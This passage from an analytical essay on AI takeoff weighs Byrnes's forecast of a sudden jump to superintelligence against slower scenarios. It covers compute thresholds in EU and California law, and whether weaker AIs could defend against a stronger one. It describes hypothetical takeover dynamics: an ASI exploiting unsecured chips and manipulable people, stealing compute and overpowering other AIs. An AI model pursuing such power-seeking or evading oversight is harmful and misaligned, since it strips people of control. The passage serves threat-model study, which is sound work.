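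The established companies are also thinking about new designs. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI. The others are larger models with more data, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

All this money counts against Byrnes's expectation that a new kind of AI would struggle to attract funding while it was still weak. Ineffable raised over a billion dollars before showing anything, and Google Cloud (2026) has agreed to supply its infrastructure. If such companies try their methods at scale early, they may also find the weak versions early, which would make the eventual jump smaller. But their secrecy fits Byrnes's forecast well, because outsiders can't tell how close any of them is.

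### How much warning each path gives

Imitators give warning through their products. Millions of people can see for themselves what a new language model does, and companies have to sell access to pay for the next one. *Foom & Doom 1* gives several reasons why the new kind of AI might never reach customers before it becomes ASI:

- Until shortly before that point, it would do nothing that language models didn't do better.
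- Its developers would need little compute and therefore little revenue.
- An engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for sale.
- The developers might hold it back for safety or ethical reasons, or simply because they were still studying it.

The point about revenue looks weaker now that SSI and Ineffable are buying large amounts of compute. Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing for a product. Greenblatt's sequence gives more warning anyway, because an early version on a big cluster would already be automating large parts of AI research.

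Only a few companies can train a leading language model, so governments could in principle watch them all. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could build the better design, with researchers using something like ten H100s. Governments could hardly watch all these groups, because ten H100s are easy to obtain and almost impossible to track. A group with a long lead could keep the algorithm secret and use some of that lead for testing, but Byrnes thinks this would slow the takeoff by months at best.

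Two laws use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

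| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 94 times | 9.4 times |
| Larger run in the example | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Human-level run in the example | 9.4 × 10²³ | 9% | 0.9% |
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 0.02% |

In the example, the company trains a human-level system on day 9 without reaching either threshold. The larger run passes the European threshold around day 11 and the Californian one around day 28. If Byrnes is right about the compute, even ASI might stay below both. SB 53's strictest duties also wouldn't apply to a company without products, however much compute it used, unless it belonged to a larger business with enough revenue.

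The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it has to know about the model first. Lower thresholds would help only up to a point, because one low enough to catch Byrnes's design would cover an enormous number of ordinary research projects. At the price quoted earlier, his 2 × 10²² FLOP costs about $13,000, compared with nearly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes considers it a waste of time even to discuss regulating researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions.

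Capability tests could fill part of the gap, since they don't depend on compute. But Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A developer would have to repeat the tests for as long as the system was running.

### Would a world full of imitators be better defended?

If capable imitators come first, people could use them to prepare for a better design by securing computer systems, watching for dangerous projects and doing safety research. Christiano has argued that well-behaved AIs can use up the "free energy" that a badly behaved one might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Free energy means unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured chips, profitable trades nobody has made and people who are easy to manipulate.

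Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy depends on the intelligence of whoever is looking for it. A world with no easy opportunities left for moderately intelligent AIs may still have plenty for a superintelligence. Even if moderately intelligent AIs had been running on chips all over the world for five years before ASI appeared, he thinks the ASI could still outbid or crush them all. He also thinks adding intermediate stages wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough to give the newcomer an overwhelming advantage.

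A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. If the whole rise multiplies ability by F and takes n steps, the largest step multiplies it by at least:

F^(1/n)

If a millionfold rise came in equal steps, each step would multiply the level by 1,000 with two steps, about 16 with five and about 2 with twenty. Byrnes considers anything close to twenty steps implausible. But language models have improved in many small steps, and progress might continue that way if a new design joined that trend, as Greenblatt expects.

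The newcomer's power would depend on its share of the world's chips as well as the size of the step, and that share would start small. Suppose, very crudely, that an AI's power is the number of chips it runs on multiplied by how much it achieves with each. The company in the example has 300,000 of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so its AI would need to achieve about 66 times as much per chip to match the AIs on all the other chips combined. If a group had only 3,000 chips, its AI would need to achieve nearly 7,000 times as much per chip.

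Imitators might therefore defend the world fairly well against a moderately better design in a small laboratory, but much less well against one in a large company. Even this limited defense assumes that the defenders cooperate and that the new AI can't take over their chips. Byrnes expects an AI that steals some chips to become better at stealing more.

He also considers an AI that makes every data centre on Earth secure and then deletes itself. Such an AI could also take over the world, so building it would create the danger it was meant to prevent. He doesn't expect much help from early versions of the new AI either, because by the time they could contribute to safety research, inventing ASI would be easier for them.

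This criticism applies less to ordinary defences that people install gradually with the help of language models, such as better-secured software. Every extra year before the discovery gives people more time to install them. But at the recent rate, the largest training runs also grow about fivefold each year, and that extra compute would be available to the new design.
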